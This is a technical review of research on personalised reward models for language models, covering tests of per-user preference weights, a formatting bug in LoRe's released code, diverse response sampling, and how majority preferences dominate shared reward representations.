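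The experiment covered 200 people from Community Alignment, each with at least 50 usable comparisons in English. The features came from Skywork, an existing reward model, which was kept frozen. Skywork alone predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and the full model with personal weights predicted about 67.0%. But the shared direction alone did just as well as the full model. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.0007 (plus or minus 0.0019), or about six fewer correct predictions in a test set of 9,010 choices.

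On both Community Alignment and PRISM, weights fitted to a randomly chosen person predicted someone else's choices about as well as that other person's own weights did.

Eldagla and colleagues also checked whether their settings had hidden a real effect. Removing the penalty on the personal parts didn't help, and personal weights still gave no benefit for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

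On the same data, LoRe largely memorised its training examples, predicting 99.5% of the choices it trained on but only 61% of the held-out ones, about three points below the base reward model. The researchers had switched off LoRe's penalty for departing from the base reward model, which they call the most favourable setting for LoRe. The comparison may still be unfair to LoRe, because the base model did better on held-out choices, so keeping LoRe closer to it might have helped.

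### Adapting to 60 new users

To test on new users, the researchers learned the features and w̄ from 140 people, froze both, and fitted only the personal part for each of the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction alone | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
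| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the shared direction. With five comparisons it was 0.0124 worse, although that difference is within the variation between runs. But in the simulations by Barreto and colleagues, personal weights began to outperform the common reward after ten choices.

The shared direction still beat the base reward model by 0.029 (2.9 points) on people whose feedback was not used in training. These people came from the same population as the training users, so the result shows zero-shot transfer to new users within that population.

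The benefit didn't extend to a different study. A shared direction learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below the base reward model's 63.6%. The two studies differ in their participants, prompts and responses, so this result can't show which of these differences matters.

### Could the method have missed personal tastes?

A result of zero could mean that personal tastes hardly affect these choices, or that the method can't detect them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted tastes in the data and tested whether the method could recover them.

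In the first control, 60 simulated users judged the same 1,200 responses written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Each user liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. A single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91%. Replacing a user's direction with another user's lowered accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points over four runs, whereas the same swap made almost no difference for real people.

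This control also confirmed that LoRe, whose weights can't be negative, needs a second feature to represent opposite tastes. LoRe scored 51% with one feature and 89% with two, while the new method scored 89% with one.

The second control used real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers picked one direction in the space of 4,096 numbers that describe each response and removed any existing preference along it. They then planted opposite preferences along that direction in two groups of users. With 15 comparisons per person, test accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preferences to 83% with them. So a shortage of data doesn't by itself prevent the method from finding personal tastes on PRISM, at least when they are strong and simple.

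Real users' preferences may be much weaker than the planted ones. The weakest planted preference was half as long as the typical difference between two responses. If those differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, any single direction would account for only 1/64 of their length, which would make the planted preference about 32 times as strong as an ordinary one.

Both controls also define tastes using Skywork's numbers, so they can't detect a taste for something those numbers leave out. The numbers may leave out a lot, because Skywork is a general reward model with no separate weights for individuals, and Barreto and colleagues found that features learned from pooled choices adapted poorly to new users.

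An average can also hide gains in a small group. If personal weights raised accuracy by five points for one person in ten, the average would rise by 0.5 points, which this test would probably detect. If they did so for only one person in 50, the average would rise by 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from variation between runs.

The sample also limits the conclusion. Most of Community Alignment isn't in English, so using only the English comparisons probably removed much of the cultural variation. The 200 people had a median of 225 comparisons each, which is plenty, although one conversation turn can produce several comparisons. PRISM covers more countries but has about a tenth as much data per person. Eldagla and colleagues conclude only that their method found no useful personal weights in these two datasets with this reward model, not that people lack individual preferences.

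Personal weights might also help during training, even if they add nothing to the final predictions. In a separate fit on Community Alignment, the shared direction from the split model scored 70.5%, while a single direction fitted on its own scored 64.9%. The personal weights could be absorbing individual quirks that would otherwise distort the shared direction, but the penalties on weight size could also explain the gap.

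### The error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that Bose, Xiong and colleagues had released for LoRe and found that it formatted chosen and rejected responses differently. It stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore pick the chosen response from the punctuation alone, without learning anything about preferences.

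The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing didn't expose it. Once Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, no better than the base reward model.

They don't name the dataset when describing the error, but it was probably PRISM. They mention elsewhere that the error forced them to process PRISM a second time, and the base reward model's accuracy on PRISM is also 59%. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) separately blame faulty data preparation for the failure to reproduce LoRe's PRISM result.

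According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the error affected the published numbers. It is less clear how the error produced them, because a model that fully exploited the punctuation would score about 98%, not the published 71%, and the common reward in the original experiment scored only 61%.

Later papers show no sign of the same error:

| Test on new PRISM users | Common reward | LoRe | Difference in points |
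|---|---|---|---|
| Bose, Xiong and colleagues (original) | 61.0% | 71.0% | +10.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | −0.5 |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 60.3% | −4.2 |

These scores don't show which preparation code each team used. *One Adapts to Any* even selects PRISM users by the same rule as the original paper. But a flaw that let a model infer the answer from punctuation should have produced much higher scores. The common reward's accuracy is also consistent with *PEBS* (2026), where a common reward predicted 64.0% of choices by 278 new PRISM users.

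Rezk and colleagues tested five other personalised methods on new PRISM users, and none beat the common reward. The closest, at 62.7%, was PReF, which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2025 and which also combines shared features with personal weights. PReF's original PRISM results used preferences that GPT-4o-mini simulated from descriptions of 1,200 users, not the users' real choices. Fifty of these simulated users judged each pair of responses.

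Rezk and colleagues used a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters and modified both PReF and LoRe, so some of the losses may come from their implementation.

### Where real people do seem to benefit

The error in LoRe's PRISM code doesn't invalidate its results on other datasets. In *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe scored 68.8% for new workers on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, compared with 68.2% for a common reward. That is a gain of 0.6 points, while Bose, Xiong and colleagues had originally reported 2.4. TL;DR suits adaptation better because each new worker supplied 50 comparisons of the same kind of text.

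Rezk and colleagues found a larger gain on TL;DR, where LoRe scored 82.6% and a common reward scored 73.7%. They describe the preferences in their version as binary and stylistic. Both scores are well above what other teams got on the workers' real choices, so this version was probably easier.

Written descriptions may work better than weights for some users. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents a method that infers a persona from someone's past choices and gives it to a language model acting as the judge. This improved accuracy by 4.4% on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. But in *One Adapts to Any*, a fine-tuned version scored 64.5% on new PRISM users, only 0.3 points above the common reward. An untrained judge hasn't learned what most users like, so part of a persona's benefit could come from conveying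 that.

A model's low accuracy for the people it serves worst may not mean that they have unusual tastes, because chance alone produces a low-scoring group when each person has few test choices. *One Adapts to Any* reports an average accuracy of 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users, even with the paper's own method. If everyone had 15 test choices and the model had the same 64% chance of predicting each one correctly, the lowest tenth would still average about 42%.

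### Does better prediction give better responses?

Even a real gain in accuracy helps users only if it improves the responses they receive. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model as it generates text. At each step, the system takes the most likely next words or word fragments, adds a multiple of each one's reward to its log-probability, and picks the one with the highest total.

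They first checked whether this combined score ranked a person's chosen response above the rejected one. A reward model's own accuracy poorly predicted the result. On TL;DR and PRISM, the correlation (Kendall's τ) between ranking methods by reward model accuracy and ranking them by performance under guidance was between 0.08 and 0.31. This means that, for any two methods, the one with the more accurate reward model also did better under guidance only 54% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

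They then built a dataset called Pref-LaMP, which pairs researchers' abstracts with the titles the researchers wrote, so they could compare generated titles with real ones instead of having another model judge them. The table shows results for a language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 126 new researchers. The last column is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share.

| Method | Accuracy at picking the real title | Overlap with the real title |
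|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 45.5 |
| Common reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating version | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| Examples from the researcher in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The common reward was almost 20 points more accurate than LoRe, but the titles it produced were no closer to the real ones. Retrieving relevant examples of the researcher's preferences and adding them to the prompt worked better than any reward model. These examples did not help the smallest language model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, on the same measure.

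Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste, however. Each rejected title belongs to a different paper on a similar topic, so nearly everyone would agree that it doesn't fit the abstract, and personal weights can add little. The examples may also have helped by showing what academic titles generally look like. Giving the model another researcher's examples would show how much of the gain depends on using the researcher's own.

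Rezk and colleagues also found that reward models are unreliable for evaluating outputs they have guided. The common reward scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although word overlap improved by only half a point. Using a different model as the evaluator may not solve the problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), scores from trained reward models had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, and strong language models did about as well. Human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which is a reason to have the intended user rate the response.

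Part of the disconnect may come from guided decoding, because it uses a reward model to score unfinished responses. Best-of-n sampling avoids this by scoring complete drafts, but Rezk and colleagues ruled it out as too slow. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests best-of-n sampling on nine datasets. Choosing among 64 drafts with a personalised ranking model gave text closer to the reference than choosing with any of four general reward models. The gains over the best general model ranged from 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, a related measure that runs from 0 to 1. Steering a single response recovered only a small part of the benefit. But the general models were not trained on these datasets' users, so the gains may come from learning tastes the users share as well as personal ones.

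### A benchmark built around personal requirements

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal preferences from general quality in *Personalized RewardBench*. They used an existing dataset of questions that lists what each user wants an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these requirements and one designed to avoid them. Human annotators scored the first kind between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements, and the second kind about 1.5.

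The most accurate reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than the best general ones. Two of them, VPL and an attention-based method called GPO, did beat a shared reward model trained on the same data by 6 to 10 points in two of the three subject areas, but scored slightly lower in the third.

This isn't a fair test of few-shot adaptation, because the benchmark has only one question per user and the researchers had to modify the personalised methods to fit it. The pairs also don't fully isolate personal taste. Annotators rated the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful than the chosen ones, and general models given no information about the user usually beat chance. Some of the listed requirements are probably things most people would want.

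Ma and colleagues find that scores on their benchmark predict the quality of responses, whether the reward is used for best-of-n sampling or to retrain the language model. The correlation is higher than for earlier personalised benchmarks. This doesn't contradict Rezk and colleagues, who turned rewards into responses differently. Ma and colleagues also judged the responses by the same kind of personal requirements they had used to build the benchmark, which makes a high correlation more likely.

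### Varying the diversity of training users

None of these experiments directly tests whether training on more diverse users improves results for new users. A direct test would keep the amount of feedback fixed, vary how much the training users differ, and measure the results on the same group of new people.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues came close with simulated users. In every condition, 1,000 training users made 45 choices each and 1,000 new users made nine each.

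| How much users differ | Common reward, new users | LoRe, new users | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most follow one of ten reward models | 86.4% | 93.3% | 6.9 |
| Moderately | 87.2% | 93.6% | 6.4 |
| Least | 93.1% | 96.1% | 3.0 |

Personal weights helped more when users differed more. But the new users became more varied along with the training users, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of diverse training data from the greater need for personalisation.

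The closest result with real people comes from Eldagla and colleagues, who randomly split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves. A shared direction learned from the first half predicted the second half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for a direction learned from the second half, so it made almost no difference which half supplied the feedback. But random halves are about equally diverse, so this doesn't show what would happen if the feedback came from a narrower group.

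None of the studies described so far tests this directly on real people, although existing data would allow a version of the test. Researchers could use PRISM participants' survey answers to form one training group with similar values and another with varied values, with the same number of people and comparisons in each. They could then train a model on each group and test both models on the same new users, with and without adaptation. If diversity works as the transfer theorems predict, the varied group's advantage should be largest after adaptation. With about 15,000 test comparisons, the standard error of each accuracy would be roughly 0.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because choices by the same person are related. The test could therefore detect a benefit of one or two points, but probably not a smaller one.

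## What if the answers people compare are all alike?

A choice between two responses shows a user's preferences only about the features on which the responses differ, so recruiting varied users is not enough to reveal varied preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a dataset can have diverse participants but let them express only a narrow range of opinions.

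The formula for the reward gap shows why. For a user with weights w₁ to w_K,

reward gap between A and B = w₁(φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)) + … + w_K(φ_K(A) − φ_K(B))

If both responses score the same on a feature, that feature's term is zero whatever weight the user gives it. In the grief example, the religious user had weights of (3, 1) on spiritual content and practical advice, and the secular user had (−1, 1).

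| Pair of replies | Difference (spiritual, practical) | Chance the religious user picks the first | Chance the secular user picks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two secular replies, the first more practical | 0, 1 | 73% | 73% |
| A spiritual reply and a secular reply | 1, −1 | 88% | 12% |

The two users have opposed values but give the same feedback on the first pair, so a thousand more pairs like it wouldn't distinguish them.

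A preference affects a choice only when a user who holds it compares responses that differ on it. If 10% of users care about formality and a random 10% of response pairs differ in it, formality influences only about 1% of choices.

### How similar are models' answers?

Developers usually collect candidate responses by drawing them independently from one or more language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how varied such responses are by drawing 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. It measured similarity on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the similarity between a model's responses to the same request averaged above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, so drawing from several models adds less variety than one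 might expect.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Neither study measured how often people would make the same comparison.

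### Comparing people's values with models' answers

For preference data, what matters is whether responses differ in ways that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two value dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and openness to social change.
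- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise individual autonomy and diversity.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries that Community Alignment covers. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help with public speaking, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. Two responses expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. A choice scored 0 if it expressed traditional or survival values, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 1 if it expressed secular-rational or self-expression values. A person's position on each dimension was their average score on it.

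The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to score the answers. People's positions covered all four combinations of values within every country, with little difference between countries. In English, almost all the models' positions combined secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' minimum on both dimensions.

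The direction of this gap is clearer than its size. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default response, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. Since the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, the 41% figure excludes many cases where people chose the kind of answer models already give. Including those choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but many people still fell on the survival side.

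Each person's position is also based on very few choices. About 70% of the requests tested these two dimensions, which is roughly seven requests per dimension for each person if they were split evenly. For a typical American, about three of those seven remain after excluding the default choices. With so few, people choosing at random would have scores with a standard deviation of about 0.24, enough to scatter them across all four quarters. So the spread doesn't prove that individuals hold stable values, although chance can't explain why the models cluster in one quarter.

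### Negatively correlated sampling

When a developer samples four responses independently, all four may lack a rare kind of response. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival response. If each response has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four has a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one, and raising that chance to 60% would take 23 responses. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably make the values expressed in the responses more varied.

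Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". The prompt names no particular values, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a survival response to 53%. The models could already write such responses but rarely did so by default.

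This also matters for few-shot adaptation, because the sets a new user chooses from must vary in the relevant features. If 15% of sets include a traditional response, a new user who sees five sets has a 44% chance of never seeing one, compared with 1% if 60% of sets include one.

### Do varied candidates improve learning?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate responses: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses from Llama with negatively correlated sampling. A GPT-4o judge acted as a user who cares about a single value and picked the response that best expressed it.

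The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models with four methods, ranging from examples in the prompt to reinforcement learning. The same judge then compared each steered model with its original version on new prompts. The table shows how often the larger model beat its original version after direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. A score of 50% means no change.

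| Target value | Independent draws, one model | Independent draws, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The exception was using examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model towards survival values, where negatively correlated sampling scored 43% and the original PRISM responses scored 49%.

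The improvement extended to secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. When all the candidates are equally secular, the judge has no basis for choosing, so the procedure breaks the tie arbitrarily. Training on these arbitrary choices teaches the model nothing about secular-rational values.

These results are strong evidence that a model can't learn a value when the candidate answers are all alike, but weaker evidence about real users, who weigh values against accuracy, tone and length. The experiment also steers a whole model towards one value at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model can adapt to a new person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the benefit of their sampling method only for these two dimensions.

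### How Community Alignment uses the method

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment. In the first turn of each conversation, participants chose among three responses generated this way and one default response. In later turns, all four responses were generated this way. Other design choices also make the dataset useful for studying new users.

| Feature | Community Alignment | PRISM | Why it helps |
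|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English comparisons | 66% | 1% | They can reveal tastes specific to a language, such as *tu* or *vous* in French |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | 2,582 | None | Shared prompts separate differences between people from differences between prompts |
| Median conversations per person | 26 | 6 | More choices make personal weights easier to estimate |
| Written feedback | Reasons for 44% of comparisons | Comments on whole conversations | Reasons can point to features the model doesn't yet represent |

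The dataset still has gaps. Every participant needed some English to follow the instructions. The researchers left politics and emotional health out of the prompts they prepared, although participants could raise such topics in prompts they wrote themselves. Many of the prepared prompts concern subjects such as travel and productivity, where values may influence people's choices less.

### Why did personal weights not help?

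Despite this design, Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights in an English subset of the dataset. The lack of other languages is probably not the main reason. The survey found far more variation within countries than between them, so an English sample should still contain plenty of disagreement about the values the survey measured.

More likely, people's choices depend mostly on qualities they agree about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find the main differences between paired responses, then measured how each difference affected people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, being direct and on topic raised a response's predicted win rate by 36 percentage points, while emphasising sustainability lowered it by 34. Most participants described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility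 to environmentalism probably isn't the main reason. The examples suggest that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. Asking a model for diverse values can therefore produce responses that people reject for being off topic, and developers learn little about people's values from those rejections.

Movva and colleagues did find a small individual signal in people's formatting preferences. Most people preferred lists to paragraphs, while an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference varied between people about twice as much as any other measured. Fitting a personal weight for this preference from 16 conversations improved predictions by 1.1% on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks likely choices above unlikely ones.

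This result may be consistent with what Eldagla and colleagues found. Movva and colleagues adjusted one weight per person, starting from the population's weight, while most of Eldagla and colleagues' models fitted several weights over features learned from the data. Estimating more weights adds noise, which could hide a gain this small. The studies also measured accuracy differently and selected different conversations.

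The frozen reward model may also have failed to capture what people disagree about. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments for each response or pair and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed, even when the responses were of similar quality.

Collecting more choices from each person may not solve the problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict individual annotators' judgments of text. In this correlational analysis, predictions were better for people who agreed more with others, but not significantly better for people who supplied more judgments.

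Some preferences may not show up in separate comparisons at all. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give equal treatment as an example. Whether a decision treats people equally depends on what happens in other cases, so a choice about one case may not reveal how much someone values equal treatment.

Of these explanations, the dominance of shared qualities has the most direct support. Researchers could test it using the prompts that at least ten people judged, keeping only the sets where people were split between equally relevant responses. They could then check whether personal weights learned from some of those sets predict choices on the rest.

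### Choosing comparisons that divide people

Developers can also look for informative comparisons before asking anyone to judge them. Suppose a system assigns a newcomer a 50% chance of being the religious user and a 50% chance of being the secular one. If the newcomer picks the spiritual reply over the secular one, the probability that they are the religious user rises to 88%. A choice between two secular replies that differ only in practical advice would leave it at 50%.

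Movva and colleagues tried this with the formatting preference. Choosing the pairs that differed most in their use of paragraphs and lists improved predictions more than choosing pairs at random, especially when each person judged only a few pairs. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) applies a similar idea during a conversation. Its system generates a pool of responses, repeatedly selects two for the user to compare, and then gives the user one response from the pool. But if every response in the pool takes the same stance, no choice of pairs can reveal whether the user wanted a different stance.

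Two newer papers address other parts of the problem. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited feedback budget among different kinds of people and comparisons, given explicit priorities about whose welfare matters most. *From Weights to Words* (2026) condenses the reasons for people's choices into named dimensions, which developers could use to design more informative comparisons.

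Choosing comparisons for purposes other than exposing disagreement can hide it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) proposes methods that favour pairs with a large expected difference in quality, which give a clear signal about what makes a response good. Suppose the spiritual reply in the grief example were also much better written, raising both users' reward gaps by 5 in its favour. The religious user would pick it 99.9% of the time and the secular user 95% of the time, so their choices would look almost identical. To expose differences in values, the responses should be about equally good in other respects.

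Asking people to compare more than two responses can also help. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) proves that some standard measures of disagreement require more information than pairwise comparisons provide. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in another, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise totals can't distinguish two opposed camps from scattered tastes. Asking each person for their favourite of the three can, because nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does.

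## When does a shared representation encode the majority's values?

A model that shares features between users defaults to the majority's values when the training data don't record who made each choice, training ends before the model has learned rare preferences, the representation has too few dimensions, or a new user has no history. Sharing features doesn't by itself favour the majority, because each user can still have their own weight on every feature. Most remedies require the developer to know something about the minority, and few can help a group with no users in the training data.

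### Training without user labels

If the data don't record who made each choice, a reward model has to give each response a single score for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this score ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting measure that here equals the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can score every response independently.

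Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that ranking responses by score and ranking them by win rate give the same order. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, a response with a higher score also has a higher actual win rate.

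Suppose 60% of users are religious, 40% are secular, and there are three possible replies to the message about grief. Religious users rank the religious reply first, a practical secular reply second and a vague secular reply last. Secular users rank the practical reply first, the vague one second and the religious one last.

| Reply | Against religious | Against practical | Against vague | Average |
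|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Practical | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The practical reply wins, although 60% of users prefer the religious one. Averaging favours broadly acceptable responses, which sometimes protects a minority. But the result depends on which responses people compare. Without the vague reply, the religious reply wins by 60% to 40%. The religious reply also wins if the developer adds a near-copy of it that everyone likes slightly less. This raises the religious reply's average to 73% and lowers the practical reply's to 60%. The majority's favourite can therefore win because most of the candidate responses are variations on it.

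Many developers also replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. The religious reply then wins, because 60% of users prefer it to each alternative. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But a single label doesn't record how many people would have chosen differently.

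Neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 80% of users with high incomes each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Including it gives an average benefit of 1.2, but 80% of the choices are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

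Despite the averaging, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average reward are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This holds for all but some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because people disagree mostly about one kind of response.

The features may suffer too, as those that Barreto and colleagues learned without user labels adapted poorly to new users.

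### Common preferences dominate the training signal

User labels only partly solve the problem. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that the most frequent comparisons dominate model updates in standard preference training.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each choice pulls the reward gap towards the chosen response by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that choice. Suppose 90 users prefer response A, 10 prefer B, and the model starts at 50%. The majority's combined pull is 45 and the minority's is 5, so the model quickly learns to favour A. Once it gives A a probability of 90%, each group's pull is 9, so they cancel and the common reward stops changing.

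At that point, each minority choice affects the model's updates nine times as much as each majority choice. If the model can tell users apart, further training should teach it the minority's preference. The majority's dominance therefore lasts only if training stops too soon, minority users supply too few choices, or the model fails to use the information it has about each person.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) observed the last of these failures in VPL, the method that encodes a person's past choices as a vector. They reversed all of a simulated user's choices and encoded them again, which should change the vector if it carries information about preferences. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the average vector roughly changed sign. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it stayed almost the same,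 so the system had become a single reward model for everyone. Kim and Kim attribute this to noisy, sparse feedback and to reward models powerful enough to fit most choices without the vector.

### How much worse do minorities fare?

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy for simulated users with common and rare preferences. Nearly all of the 100 users they simulated on PersonalLLM followed one of ten existing reward models. They defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the other users agreed with least often.

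Their second dataset, DSP, contains responses in five styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% a business style, and 5% each of the other three. Each choice was between the user's preferred style and one picked at random from the other four.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
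| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Three methods scored between 30% and 34% for DSP's minorities, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means they were predicting the majority's choices. A model that ranked the styles by popularity for everyone would score 25%, because it would get every comparison with the academic or business style wrong and half of the comparisons between minority styles right.

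VPL and GPO scored almost the same as the common reward on DSP, which suggests that they mostly failed to use the information about each user. Zhao and colleagues blame the scores on the imbalance in the training data, but P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user, reached 69.7% on the same data. The imbalance may explain the smaller gap that remains with P-RLHF.

PAFO builds on P-RLHF and raises minority accuracy by a further 4.7 points on PersonalLLM and 4.8 on DSP. Simply giving minority users' choices 10% to 30% more weight achieves about two-thirds of that gain on both datasets, although it lowers accuracy for DSP's majority by two points. The PersonalLLM minority made only 300 test choices, so PAFO's lead over reweighting there is five more correct predictions.

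All of these users had also supplied training choices. The experiment tests new choices by known people, not transfer to new users.

Real minorities may fare better. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM participants into groups by persona, with between 18 and 930 samples per group. Its accuracy was 65.3% over all samples and 65.2% when every group counted equally. The standard deviation between groups was 4 points, no more than chance would produce in groups of this size. But a small group doesn't necessarily have unusual tastes, and most choices in PRISM may depend on qualities that nearly everyone values. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) defines minority users more directly, as those whose choices the majority vote predicts less than half the time.

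### Too few dimensions for a rare feature

Even a well-trained model with user labels loses some preferences if its rank is too low. The earlier three-feature population, in which 5% of users love formality, shows which ones. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the model can represent only two directions. It must then discard one direction, a unit vector v.

As in the earlier analysis of diversity, a user with true weights w loses only the part along v, so their squared error is (w · v)². Averaged over all users, this is

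average error = vᵀGv = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + λ₃c₃²

where G is the second-moment matrix, the λs are its eigenvalues, and the cs measure how far v points along each eigenvector. The three squares c₁², c₂² and c₃² sum to one, so the average error is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is smallest when all the weight falls on the smallest eigenvalue, so the best rank-two model discards that eigenvector. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, give the general rule: the best approximation of rank d keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

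In this population, the eigenvalues are about 1.16, 0.089 and 0.039. The discarded vector has components of roughly −0.20 for advice, 0.37 for spiritual content and 0.91 for formality. Measured by squared components, it is 82% formality, 14% spiritual content and 4% advice.

| Training users | Share | True weights | Weights in the rank-two model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like spiritual content | 85.5% | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.0001 |
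| Dislike spiritual content | 9.5% | 1, −0.5, 0 | 0.93, −0.36, 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Value formality | 5% | 1, 0, 1 | 1.14, −0.27, 0.35 | 0.51 |

The majority loses almost nothing. The model partly merges the two minorities, one that dislikes spiritual content and one that wants formality, so each appears to share the other's preference. More choices from these users wouldn't separate the two groups.

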